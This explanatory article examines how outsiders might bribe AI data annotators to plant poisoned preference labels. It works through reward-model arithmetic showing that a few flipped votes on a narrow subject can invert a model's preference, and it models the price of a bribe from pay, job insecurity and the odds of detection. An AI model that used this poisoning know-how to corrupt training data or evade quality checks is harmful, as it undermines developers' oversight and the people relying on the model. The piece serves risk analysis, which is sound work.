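# Bribing data annotators: how pay, anonymity, jurisdiction and oversight set the price of malicious labels

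## Who labels AI training data, and what a bribed annotator could change

Data annotation is the work of labelling, ranking, correcting and writing the examples from which an AI model learns. Annotators, here meaning people paid to do this, mostly work for a company other than the one that builds the model, and many work from home. Their judgements shape much of a chatbot's manner, including how blunt it is, how readily it flatters and what it refuses to do. Anyone who can change those judgements can therefore change the model to some degree. Security researchers call the deliberate corruption of training data "data poisoning". Their best-known examples involve tampering with web pages, but bribing an annotator might have the same effect.

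Suppose a remote worker rates chatbot answers through an online platform, and a stranger offers to pay for a few hundred ratings that prefer the worse answer whenever a question touches a certain subject. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* quotes a Guardian report that one rater of Google's Gemini chatbot had ten minutes for each task. At that pace, three hundred ratings take fifty hours, and much longer if the subject seldom comes up. How much the stranger would have to pay depends on what the worker earns, what the worker would lose if caught, and how likely anyone is to notice. What the stranger would get for the money also matters.

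### From one rating to a trained model

Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text and then refine it. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* explains that annotators help refine the model by supplying labelled examples of right and wrong answers, and then by ranking the model's own answers. A preference label is a judgement about which of two or more answers is better.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes how contractors on this OpenAI project produce labels. They pick a task from a dashboard, read a real ChatGPT user's conversation, summarise what the user seems to want, and then rate and criticise a set of ChatGPT's answers. They do not see the username, but they sometimes see a summary of what that person has used the chatbot for. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review.

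Project Lily's contractors knew whose chatbot they were rating, but many annotators don't. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* reports that employers commonly assign work without naming the client or the purpose of the labels. Nobody told the Mercor worker in Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* whose model she was training. A worker who doesn't know the client can't promise a briber access to a particular model.

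A reviewer may be the next person to see the label. Citing internal documents, Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors on some OpenAI projects check other contractors' work. They mainly look for secret use of AI. They are told to judge the overall pattern and to keep their reasons from the suspected worker, who could otherwise learn to hide it better. So a reviewer sees ratings, comments and perhaps how fast the worker finished, but not a private message from a stranger offering a bribe.

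The vendor, the company that supplies annotation to AI developers, is the next level above the reviewer. It pays the worker directly or through a subcontractor, so it is best placed to connect a label with a name. But that name may be wrong. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found people selling accounts on the platform Outlier, so the person who passed the identity check may not be the one doing the rating.

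The developer at the end of the chain buys from many vendors at once. Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, traced at least 30 vendors supplying Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon alone appeared to use 18. Some vendors, like Sama and TELUS Digital, are outsourcing firms that employ or contract their workers, while others, like Mercor and Scale AI, are platforms that give tasks to a large online pool. Unlike any single worker, a developer can compare labels from thousands of workers, but it may know each worker only as an account number. Outsiders know even less. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used.

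Then the label stops being something a person looks at. The developer uses it to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of a human judge. The usual mathematics is the Bradley–Terry model, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, set out. Every answer gets a score R, and the probability that an annotator prefers answer y to answer x is

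e^R(y) / (e^R(x) + e^R(y)).

If two answers have equal scores, an annotator is equally likely to choose either. If the scores differ by 1.1, about three annotators in four choose the higher-scoring answer. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' labels as probable as possible.

Suppose annotators have compared a frank answer with a flattering one 400 times and preferred the frank one 300 times. The gap in reward scores that best fits these votes is ln(300/100), or about 1.1 in favour of frankness. If a bribed worker reverses 150 of those 300 votes, the count becomes 150 to 250, the gap becomes −0.5, and the reward model scores the flattering answer higher. With 40,000 comparisons in the same proportion, the same 150 reversals would only move the gap from 1.10 to 1.08, so a buyer would want a narrow subject on which few people have voted. This is a simplified example, because real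 reward models are neural networks that carry each label's effect over to similar prompts.

The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot toward answers that score well. An error in the reward model can therefore affect answers to questions that no annotator saw. Nobody can recover one worker's ratings by inspecting the finished chatbot.

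A buyer might also want a backdoor, which is better hidden than a general bias. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* describes a backdoor as a weakness that stays in the poisoned model until a particular input triggers it. How much an annotator could contribute to one depends on the job. Wu and colleagues assume that their attacker can reverse preferences but can't change the texts being compared, because the developer has usually fixed those in advance. An annotator who writes both the question and the example answer has much more control over the training data.

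### The workforce in 2026

The best-known annotators are the worst paid. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) reports on Kenyan workers who train AI, moderate content and staff sex chatbots, and who have formed the Data Labelers Association to press for better terms. General annotation covers many small jobs, such as marking pedestrians in street images for self-driving cars, sorting credit-card transactions and rating chatbot replies. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) points out that people have to sort and annotate the material a model learns from before it can write an autopsy report. Some annotators work in richer countries. A British worker in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* started at 15 dollars an hour, questioning AI systems and judging whether their replies were correct, concise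 and suitable. In Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, American data workers complain of low wages, time pressure and unclear evaluation.

A second workforce of programmers, lawyers, bankers, journalists and people with doctorates has grown up alongside them. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that their rates reach $150 an hour or more. A researcher who wrote hard questions for OpenAI to test ChatGPT's reasoning told Stanford HAI that he earned $100 an hour. Not all of these workers are financially secure. Many took the work after a layoff or after graduating into a bad job market, and the projects can end without warning.

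The projects are also large, so a briber has many people to approach. A single Mercor project for Meta had about 5,000 labellers at its peak, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*, and one of the OpenAI documents that Cox obtained mentions projects with more than ten thousand contractors. But one person's share of the labels on a project that size is tiny, unless the work is split by subject and only a few people cover the subject the briber is targeting.

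AI models now produce some of the labels too. In 2022 Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares two answers against written principles and labels the less harmful one as preferred. Developers have since widely used models as graders, though they don't publish how they divide the work between people and models. Some of the shift is unofficial, and Cox's contractors describe colleagues losing their jobs "all the time" for having a chatbot do the rating.

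People, often annotators, decide what an AI grader rewards, and they can be bribed even though the grader can't. On the Mercor project that Briefly describes, hundreds of people wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed checklists of what made an answer ideal. If a developer then has a model grade thousands of answers against such a checklist, one bad line in the checklist does more harm than one bad rating. Automation probably reduces the number of people worth bribing but increases the harm that some of those who remain could do.

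Plenty of annotation has no bearing on safety at all. A wrong label on a restaurant review makes a model slightly worse at restaurant reviews. The work that matters more includes:

- rating answers for sycophancy or for posing as a person, which Project Lily's contractors do (several lawsuits blame an over-flattering ChatGPT model for contributing to suicides);
- testing chatbots after release for harmful output, such as instructions for violence or self-harm, which Silva lists among the growing kinds of data work;
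- flagging conversations that raise a safety concern, where the harm would come from staying silent;
- writing the examples and checklists that teach a model what to refuse;
- labelling data for systems that act in the physical world, like self-driving cars.

### Planted labels and merely bad ones

A bribed annotator's labels would be mixed in with many bad labels that have nothing to do with bribery. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) cites a study of Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in which 25 to 35 percent of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. Most of these come from haste, boredom or people gaming the payment system. In the sum above, a worker who clicks at random pulls the gap toward zero but on average can't push it past zero. Deliberate mislabelling pushes in one direction, so a smaller amount can do more damage.

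Planted labels are hard to tell apart from honest disagreement. One annotator may find a blunt answer refreshing while another finds it rude, and neither is lying. Central to Wu and colleagues' argument is that a preference has no true answer to check against, so even a person reading through the labels can't reliably pick out the poisoned ones. This makes bribery harder to detect, and it also means that a crude check would treat an honest worker with unusual taste as a saboteur.

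Data theft is a different offence from label tampering, because a worker who copies prompts or guidelines for an outsider gives away secrets but doesn't change the model. Google cut ties with Scale AI in 2025 after Meta announced that it was buying 49 percent of the company. The reported worry was that Meta would learn Google's plans and see its data, not that it would tamper with Google's labels.

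### Who might pay

States are the obvious candidates to bribe annotators. Hershkovitz puts them at the top of his list of possible poisoners and supposes that they would want to weaken an adversary's trust in AI-assisted intelligence or disrupt the systems that support its decisions. He also describes a Russian-linked network of fake news sites whose links appeared more than 1,900 times across 44 language editions of Wikipedia, which developers use to train models. A government willing to make that effort might well pay annotators for a few hundred ratings on how a chatbot discusses a war.

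Spies are interested in AI companies. Prokerala's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) relays a New York Times finding that these companies are under growing pressure from China, Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in roughly the first ten months of 2026, compared with 14 in all of 2025. Both reports are mainly about stealing technology, so they are better evidence that potential buyers of malicious labels exist than that those buyers want labels.

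Criminals would have more modest aims. They could profit from a fraud-detection model that overlooks a certain kind of transaction, and sorting card transactions is ordinary annotation work. A company might want a chatbot to describe a competitor's product less favourably, an example from Wu and colleagues, or might want to make a rival's model worse in general. The company and its rival could share a vendor. American data-labelling firms take in roughly $500 million a year from China's six biggest AI labs, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

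Unlike the others, some political groups might not need to pay annotators. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* covers activists who hope to make chatbots useless by corrupting their training data, and an annotator who shares that hope could mislabel data without a bribe. A group with a narrower cause might try to get annotators to give low scores to one kind of information, such as vaccine advice, which Wu and colleagues mention.

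### No known case

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of an outsider bribing an annotator to plant labels. Researchers have long treated it as possible. Wu and colleagues write that an attacker could bribe annotators, and MITRE's *Data*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists outside labelling services as a way for attackers to reach private datasets. Hershkovitz writes that adversaries increasingly exploit crowdsourced labelling, but the works he cites for this claim are technical research. None of his four case studies, two of which are researchers' own demonstrations, involves an annotator.

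The closest thing to direct evidence comes from a contractor who had trained models for several AI companies and told Cox they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the training. The account includes no mention of outside payment. It comes from one anonymous person, who doubted that the sabotage made much difference because hundreds of others were also rating answers. Still, it suggests that at least one worker was willing to give bad labels without being paid extra for them. A buyer would want something harder, because the worker would have to give wrong answers on one chosen subject and do good work on everything else to keep the job.

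There may be no known case of a bribed annotator because nobody has tried it. Tampering with web data can be very cheap, and it requires no accomplice who might talk. Researchers showed in 2023 that about $60 would let an attacker poison 0.01 percent of some large image datasets. But web text and images mostly enter at the start of training, while preference labels come in near the end and directly affect how the model behaves, so poisoning web data isn't a perfect substitute for bribing an annotator. It's also possible that somebody has tried bribery and nobody noticed. A planted preference looks like an opinion, and a vendor that drops a worker for poor quality has little reason to investigate whether someone else was paying them, and even less reason to announce what it finds.

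The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence for or against such bribery, and it doesn't show how much a bribe would cost. Any estimate has to come from a model of how a worker decides whether to accept, checked against known bribes to people in comparable positions, such as spies, hired saboteurs and support staff at outsourcing firms.

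## An economic model of the price of a bribe

A worker's bribe price is the smallest payment for which that worker would mislabel on purpose. No study appears to have measured it for annotators, but economists have studied similar choices by burglars, police officers and employees who slack off. Three of their works, published between 1968 and 1984, are enough to build a rough formula. It shows which features of a job lower the bribe price, though it can't predict what a particular person would do.

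### Crime, bribery and shirking

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968, treats an offence as an ordinary economic choice. People commit one if they expect to get more out of it than they would from spending the same time and effort on something else. Suppose the offence brings a gain Y, the chance of conviction is p, and the punishment is as bad as losing f dollars. The expected benefit is then

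p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U converts money into satisfaction. Y includes any pleasure in the act, and f can stand for prison as well as a fine, since a prisoner loses earnings and freedom. Becker assumes that offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. He doesn't assume that they calculate quickly or know the true odds. He also allows people to differ in their willingness to break the law, without trying to explain why.

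Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, apply this reasoning to people who enforce rules and might take money to look away. Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, sets out their model. An official earns a wage w and could earn v elsewhere. One who takes a bribe b keeps both the job and the bribe if nobody notices. If somebody does notice, which happens with probability p, the official loses both and goes back to earning v. Taking the bribe and refusing it are equally attractive when

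w = pv + (1 − p)(b + w), or b = (w − v) × p / (1 − p).

The model has no conscience in it, and dismissal is the only punishment.

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, argue that employers pay more than they need to fill a job because they can't watch everyone all the time. If fired workers could immediately get an identical job, they would lose nothing by being fired, and everyone would shirk. So employers raise wages. At higher wages they hire fewer people, and a fired worker then faces a spell of unemployment. Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that all workers are identical and indifferent to risk, that employers always fire a shirker they catch, and that the next employer doesn't hold the firing against the worker. A bribed annotator gains money from an outsider rather than saved effort, but risks losing the job just as a shirker does.

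### The formula

Suppose a stranger pays an annotator b dollars in advance to mislabel some answers. The annotator earns w dollars a month, could earn v elsewhere, and expects to stay for another T months. An honest annotator earns wT over that period. One who takes the bribe gets b immediately, and then there are two possibilities:

- with probability 1 − p, nobody catches them and they still earn wT;
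- with probability p, the vendor soon catches and dismisses them, so they earn only vT and also face an expected legal penalty F.

Mislabelling may also have a moral cost m, the sum that would just make up for the guilt of doing it. The bribe price is the value of b at which accepting leaves the annotator exactly as well off as refusing:

b + (1 − p)wT + p(vT − F) − m = wT.

The difference w − v is the job rent, the amount by which the job pays more than the worker's outside option. Calling it R and rearranging gives

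b = p(RT + F) + m.

The bribe has to cover everything the worker would lose if caught, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, plus the moral cost.

In Becker and Stigler's version of this model, an official who is caught loses the bribe, whereas an annotator who has already received the money would probably keep it. This difference barely changes the price when the probability of detection is 5 percent. At 50 percent, a worker who would have to give the money back if caught would ask for twice as much as one who could keep it.

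Suppose an annotator earns $200 a month, could earn $120 elsewhere, and expects to stay for six months. The rent is then $80 a month, or $480 in total. If the detection probability is 5 percent and there is no legal penalty or moral cost, the bribe price is 5 percent of $480, or $24. These numbers are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Change to the example | Bribe price |
|---|---|
| None | $24 |
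| The worker expects to stay one month | $4 |
| Detection probability is 50 percent | $240 |
| Pay is $400 | $84 |
| Pay is $400 and the outside option is $320 | $24 |
| Pay is $400 and detection probability is 50 percent | $840 |
| Detection probability is zero, at any pay | $0 |

### Pay, rent and risk

Doubling the worker's pay more than triples the bribe price, because the outside option stays at $120 and the rent rises from $80 to $280. But if other employers also raise their pay by $200, the price falls back to $24. A programmer who earns $100 an hour and could immediately earn the same elsewhere has no rent, so in this model the threat of dismissal has no deterrent effect. In reality, a highly paid specialist may also have a professional reputation to protect. Shapiro and Stiglitz leave reputation out, and they expect their argument to apply best in the lower-paid part of the labour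 market, where employers look less closely at work histories.

Rent can come from cheating as well as from wages. Olken describes research by Niehaus and Sukhtankar on an Indian public-works programme in which officials stole money by putting fake workers on the rolls. When theft from one type of project became more lucrative, officials stole less from the other type, apparently to protect a job that had become more valuable to them. By the same logic, an annotator who earns the same pay for less work by secretly having a chatbot do the rating has an extra reason not to attract attention.

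Higher pay raises the bribe price in proportion to the probability of detection. Raising pay from $200 to $400 adds $60 to the price when that probability is 5 percent, $600 when it is 50 percent, and nothing when it is zero. Better detection also adds nothing if the worker earns no rent from the job, fears no prosecution and feels no guilt.

The formula treats a 5 percent chance of losing $480 as being as bad as a certain loss of $24. Most people living on $200 a month would probably find the gamble worse. Becker's U can express this preference. If a given percentage change in income matters equally to the worker at any starting income, the price in the example rises from $24 to about $30. A worker who enjoys risk would accept less than $24.

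Attitudes to risk also affect which deterrent works better. In the formula, doubling the chance of getting caught has the same effect as doubling the loss. Becker shows that people who like risk respond more to the chance of getting caught, and people who dislike it respond more to the size of the punishment. He cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. But it's doubtful whether annotators share the risk preferences of people who commit robbery and burglary.

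Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) point out in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* that real employers don't make up for a tiny chance of detection with an enormous penalty, although in theory they could. Bank of America, for example, spent about $1 million a year and used 20 people to monitor 3,500 credit-card staff. Dickens and colleagues think the most likely reasons are that the law limits the penalties employers can write into contracts and that harsh punishment damages morale. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, add that a fine can't exceed what the offender owns. Prison could still make F large, but only if somebody prosecutes. If one caught worker in a hundred faced a punishment as bad as losing $10,000, F would be $100 and the bribe price would rise by only $5.

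### How long the job will last

T depends on how soon the job would have ended anyway and on how soon a dismissed worker could find another one like it. Shapiro and Stiglitz's equations include both. Let s be the monthly chance that the job ends for unrelated reasons, a the monthly chance that an unemployed worker finds an equally good job, and r the monthly rate at which the worker discounts future income. In their model, the value of keeping the job is the monthly rent divided by a + s + r, so T in the bribe formula corresponds to

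T = 1 / (a + s + r).

If the job has a one-in-six chance of ending each month and the other two terms are zero, T is six months, as in the example. If a dismissed worker also has a one-in-six chance each month of finding an equally good job, T falls to three months and the bribe price falls to $12. This could easily happen in annotation, where several platforms offer similar work. Being banned by one vendor does a bribed worker little harm if another will hire them the next week.

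As T approaches zero, the threat of dismissal disappears. Economists call this the last-period problem. A worker who knows a project ends today has no future wages to lose, whether the job pays $2 an hour or $200. Only the legal penalty and the moral cost remain in the formula. Shapiro and Stiglitz write that someone who has to leave anyway "might as well cheat on the firm".

Annotators will think this way even without a dismissal notice if projects often end without warning, because they will expect every job to be short. If a project has a one-in-two chance of ending each month, T is two months and the bribe price is $8. A vendor can therefore make bribery cheaper just by ending projects unpredictably. Economists have proposed holding back part of a worker's pay until the end of the job, so that the worker still has something to lose on the last day.

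Urgent need also shortens T. Suppose the annotator in the example has borrowed from a moneylender at 20 percent a month. A dollar in three months is then worth much less to the annotator than a dollar now. With r at 0.2, T falls to about 2.7 months and the bribe price to about $11. Need can therefore raise the price above $24 if a poor worker fears losing a steady income, or lower it if the worker has a debt due on Friday.

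Sudden losses of income seem to change people's behaviour. *The Impact of an Unexpected Wage Cut on Corruption* compares Romania's public schools, where staff took an unexpected pay cut in 2010, with private schools, where they didn't. Results in the national school-leaving exam improved in the public schools relative to the private ones, and allegations of fraud and bribery against school principals reached a record number. The study attributes the improvement to corruption by staff who needed or wanted the money. Exam results are only indirect evidence of bribery, but they changed in the direction the formula predicts. In the annotator example, cutting pay from $200 to $150 lowers the rent from $80 to $30 and the bribe price from $24 to $9.

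### What counts as getting caught

The detection probability p is the chance that the vendor notices the bad labels, blames the right annotator and dismisses that person. It can be far lower than the chance of an inspection. In Indonesia, Olken raised the chance of a government audit of village road projects from 4 percent to 100 percent. The share of spending that went missing fell from about 28 percent to 19 percent, so most of the theft continued. Auditors found something wrong in 90 percent of villages, but it was mostly poor paperwork, which doesn't prove theft. Similarly, a vendor that checks every label might struggle to prove that a bad one was deliberate.

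Dismissing honest annotators by mistake is unfair to them and also weakens the deterrent further. Polinsky and Shavell show that punishing innocent people makes honesty less attractive, because the *extra* risk of committing an offence is what deters people. Suppose a vendor wrongly drops 3 percent of its honest annotators for poor quality and drops 5 percent of bribed ones. Taking the bribe then adds only two percentage points of risk, and the price of the bribe falls from $24 to $9.60.

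The detection probability also depends on how many malicious labels the buyer requests from one worker. If each label independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the worker, fifty labels give a detection probability of about 5 percent and a bribe price of about $23. Three hundred labels raise these to about 26 percent and $124. The total price rises with the worker's risk, but the price per label hardly changes.

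The number of other corrupt workers may also matter. Olken considers a case in which the chance of detection falls as corruption spreads, perhaps because fewer honest people are left to report it. The same workplace can then end up either mostly honest or mostly corrupt, and a temporary crackdown can have a permanent effect. This could apply to annotators, because vendors often check them by comparing them with one another. But on a large project, someone would have to bribe a great many workers before honest labels became unusual, except on a subject that only a few people cover.

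### Why most people might refuse

So far the moral cost has been zero, which is surely wrong for most people. In the example, a worker with a moral cost of $500 has a bribe price of $524. Some people would refuse any amount, and for others, like the contractor who told Cox about sabotaging training, the moral cost may be negative.

Exam graders in one experiment faced a situation close to an annotator's. Armantier and Boly (2008), in *Can Corruption Be Studied in the Lab?*, paid people to mark 20 exam papers, some in a laboratory in Montreal and some in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, where the graders thought it was an ordinary job. The eleventh paper came with money and a note asking the grader to find few mistakes. Older, more religious and more skilled graders were less likely to take the money. Higher pay also made graders less likely to accept, although the experiment in *A market for integrity*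 found that a salary increase had little or no effect on bribery.

Some of the graders' behaviour doesn't fit the formula well. Monitoring and the threat of a penalty had no significant effect on whether they took the money, and a bigger bribe increased corruption in Ouagadougou but not in Montreal. A later article, *A controlled field experiment on corruption* (Armantier and Boly, 2011), reports that monitoring and punishment can deter corruption, but its results don't rule out that more intense monitoring also weakens people's own reasons for being honest. That would mean p and m aren't independent. Suppose a vendor raises the detection probability from 5 to 10 percent, which adds $24 to the financial part of the bribe price. If workers resent the extra monitoring so much that their moral cost falls by $30, the total price of a bribe falls by $6.

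Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) also found large differences between people in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, a study that varied how closely an American telemarketing company monitored its call-centre staff. A significant share of the staff behaved as "rational cheaters", breaking the rules when they stood to gain. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, the study covered 768 employees who phoned people to ask for donations, and those who scored below the median on questions about their attitudes recorded 79 percent more bad calls. Conscience restrained other employees, and its strength depended partly on how they felt about their employer. An annotator who feels cheated by a vendor may therefore have a lower moral cost than one who feels fairly treated, even if they earn the same.

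Minor dishonesty at work is common but far from universal. Dickens and colleagues cite a 1983 study in which about 27 percent of hospital employees took supplies at least once a year and about 9 percent of manufacturing workers falsified their time cards. Deliberately corrupting an AI model for a stranger is more serious than taking supplies, although a worker who doesn't know what the labels are for may not see it that way.

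### From one worker's price to a deal

The bribe price is the least a worker would accept, and a buyer may have to pay well above it. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the two sides split the gain from a corrupt deal according to their bargaining power. If the labels are worth $1,000 to a buyer and the worker's minimum is $24, an even split gives a payment of $512. But an annotator may not know what the labels are worth, and the buyer may be able to approach thousands of other people, so the payment could end up much closer to $24.

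A deal that would benefit both sides can still fail, according to Polinsky and Shavell, because one party may come back later and demand more, or because each may misjudge what the other would accept. Both problems apply to bribing an annotator. A stranger with proof of the first bribe could threaten to expose the worker unless they do more for nothing. The stranger may also never pay. If the buyer offers to pay only after the work is done, and the worker thinks there's a one-in-two chance of being paid, the buyer has to promise $48 for the offer to be worth $24. Paying in advance protects the worker but not the buyer, because the worker can take the money and label honestly, and the buyer usually can't see the labels. Some people do return the favour without being forced to, as the graders who took Armantier and Boly's bribe were more likely to go easy on the briber's paper, but that was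 a single exam paper and not weeks of work.

A buyer can deal with only the most willing annotators, so these obstacles and the large number of people who would refuse don't make a workforce safe. Suppose that 95 of 100 annotators would refuse any offer and the other five have no moral cost. A survey would suggest that the group was almost impossible to bribe, yet the buyer could get five of them for $24 each. Dickens and colleagues similarly argue that when workers differ in their honesty and an employer can't tell who is who, it usually isn't worth paying or monitoring enough to deter all of them. How many willing workers a buyer would need depends on how the developer collects and combines their labels.

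The buyer also can't tell which annotators would accept, and anyone who refuses may report the offer. If a buyer approaches annotators one at a time, one in ten accepts, and one in ten of those who refuse tells the vendor, the buyer has only a 53 percent chance of recruiting somebody before the first report. An anonymous buyer might lose little from a report and start again elsewhere. But the vendor would now know to look for planted labels, which would raise the detection probability, and with it the bribe price, for everyone still working on the project.

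## Annotators' pay and job security

The threat of dismissal deters an annotator from taking a bribe only if the job is worth keeping, which depends on what it pays and how long it is likely to last. Nobody has reliable worldwide figures for either. The best evidence comes from small surveys of workers in Kenya and the United States, and from job advertisements.

### What annotators earn

WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (5 June 2026) gives preliminary results from a survey of Kenyan data workers that the wage-research organisation ran with the Data Labelers Association. The 57 respondents were about 27 years old on average, and most had a bachelor's degree. In the month before the survey, women earned an average of KSh 21,850 (about $170) and men KSh 26,100 (about $200) from their main platform or outsourcing firm. These averages are not adjusted for hours worked.

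After adjusting for hours, WageIndicator found that 94 percent of the women and 72 percent of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, although no minimum wage legally covers their work. Far fewer earned what WageIndicator calls a living tariff, which is enough to live on after paying for the internet access, power and insurance that self-employed workers have to buy. None of the women reached it. Two in ten men did, some by working extremely long hours, and some men reported 229 paid hours in the month.

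The sample is small and probably not representative. People volunteered for the survey, the association helped distribute it, and it went out while many Kenyan data workers were losing their jobs.

American annotators earn much more. In a survey of 160 data workers that Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity published in 2025, the median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. That is $22,620 a year, about nine times what the Kenyan men earned. Even so, a quarter of the workers relied on public assistance, and 86 percent worried about meeting their financial responsibilities.

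Specialists can find much better rates. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects hourly rates from platforms' public job boards. It covered 3,988 openings on 4 December 2026. For red-teaming, or trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, the median rate open to US residents was $90 an hour, with rates from $50 at Mercor to $150 at AfterQuery. For law, medicine and finance, the platforms' rates ranged from $24 to $300.

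These are advertised rates, and advertisements don't show how many people a platform hires or how many hours of work they get. A doctor who gets ten hours of work a month at $180 an hour makes slightly less than the median American data worker.

None of these sources shows what annotators could earn elsewhere, so the job rent can't be calculated from them. But the rent can't exceed the wage, which is the most a worker can lose by being dismissed. A Kenyan man who earns $200 a month and expects to stay for six months can lose at most $1,200. If the chance of detection is 5 percent, and he fears no prosecution and feels no guilt, his bribe price is at most $60. For the median American worker, the same calculation gives a limit of about $570.

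Below that limit, a badly paid worker can still earn a high rent and so have a lot to lose. Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data in Kenya for eight years, told WageIndicator that ordinary companies don't value his experience, so his only options are other jobs in data labelling and AI. If a worker like him earned $200 a month and could make only $50 elsewhere, his rent would be $150, almost double the $80 in the earlier example.

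The cost of losing a job varies even more among well-paid specialists. A red-teamer who loses a job at $150 an hour and can only find one at $50 loses $10,000 over a hundred hours of work. A red-teamer who earns $50 an hour and could move to the platform paying $150 loses nothing. Two people with the same skills doing the same work could therefore require very different bribes.

### Insecure work

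A worker can be well paid and still expect to lose the job next month. Job insecurity affects the bribe price mostly by shortening how long the worker expects to stay, though some kinds also change the rent.

Annotation contracts are often short. WageIndicator reports that the vendor CloudFactory now offers three- and six-month contracts on new projects, and treats this as progress. A worker halfway through a three-month contract that won't be renewed has six weeks of rent left to lose. If the rent is $80 a month and the detection probability is 5 percent, the bribe price is $6, compared with $12 halfway through a six-month contract. But even three months may be an improvement for a worker who previously had no guarantee beyond the next task. The prospect of renewal would raise the price further, because the worker would still have something to lose on the last day.

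Expected future income seems to restrain people. Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2012), in *Corruption Dynamics*, estimate that officials' wish to protect future takings from India's public-works programme cut the effect of a wage rise on theft by about 64 percent. An annotator who expects months of honest pay has a similar reason for caution.

Unpaid waiting lowers the rent. Two-thirds of the American workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30 percent said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone with the median pay and hours makes $435 a week, for 29 hours at $15. If that person also waits eight hours without pay, the real rate falls to less than $12 an hour. A job that paid $12 for all 37 hours would then be slightly better, and the annotation job would have no rent. But if every available alternative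 also involves unpaid waiting, the outside option is worth less too, and the annotation job may still have a rent.

Workers can also lose access to a platform without warning. If a platform closes 2 percent of accounts each month for reasons unrelated to bribery, and nothing else ends the job, a worker can expect to stay 50 months. If it closes 20 percent, the expected stay is five months, and the bribe price in the $80 example drops from $200 to $20. Workers who can buy someone else's account, as AlgorithmWatch found people doing on Outlier, lose even less from dismissal because they can quickly return.

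A vendor can also lose a major client, as Sama did in Nairobi. In February 2026, Sama workers told two Swedish newspapers that they had seen people having sex and using the toilet in footage from Meta's smart glasses. Less than two months later, Meta cancelled its contract with Sama, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. Meta blamed Sama's standards, which Sama disputed, and a Kenyan workers' organisation alleged that Meta was reacting to the staff speaking out.

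On 16 April, Sama issued a redundancy notice covering 1,108 employees, most of whom worked on the cancelled programme, according to allAfrica's *Sama to Lay Off 1,108 Nairobi Staff After Meta Contract Exit*. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses* reports that they were given six days' notice. In November, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that the company was winding down and selling its assets.

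Six days of an $80 monthly rent is worth $16. At a 5 percent detection probability, the threat of losing it would add only 80 cents to the bribe price. This applies only if the workers can still submit labels during their notice period. A buyer would also have to reach them within those few days, unless rumours had convinced them earlier that the contract was ending.

The layoffs had mixed effects on annotators at other companies. Mwaura kept his job but didn't know whether he would still have it in a month or two, which shortened his expected stay. But more than a thousand experienced people were suddenly looking for similar work, which made a lost job harder to replace and so raised the rent of anyone still employed. It isn't clear which effect was larger.

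The dispute over why Meta left may also affect whether workers report bribes. Workers who believe their colleagues lost their jobs for speaking out might hesitate to tell a vendor about a stranger offering money, in case the vendor loses its client over the report. That would make it safer for a buyer to approach workers.

Workers had more protection in a similar layoff in Spain. The Canadian firm Telus cut 2,062 content moderators in Barcelona in 2025 after its contract with Meta ended, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). The main unions negotiated a redundancy package, although a smaller union is asking a court to cancel the layoffs, arguing that they were retaliation. Workers who would forfeit such a package if caught cheating still have something to lose in their final week.

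### Does higher pay reduce corruption?

The formula predicts that higher pay deters bribery only when there is a real chance of getting caught. Nobody seems to have tested this on annotators, but economists have tested it on officials, with conflicting results.

The clearest support comes from Di Tella and Schargrodsky's *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (2003), which tracked what public hospitals in Buenos Aires paid for basic supplies during a crackdown in 1996 and 1997. These were standard products, so a hospital that paid unusually high prices was either wasting money or letting someone take a cut. Prices fell by 15 percent in the first nine months, then rose again but stayed 10 percent below their original level.

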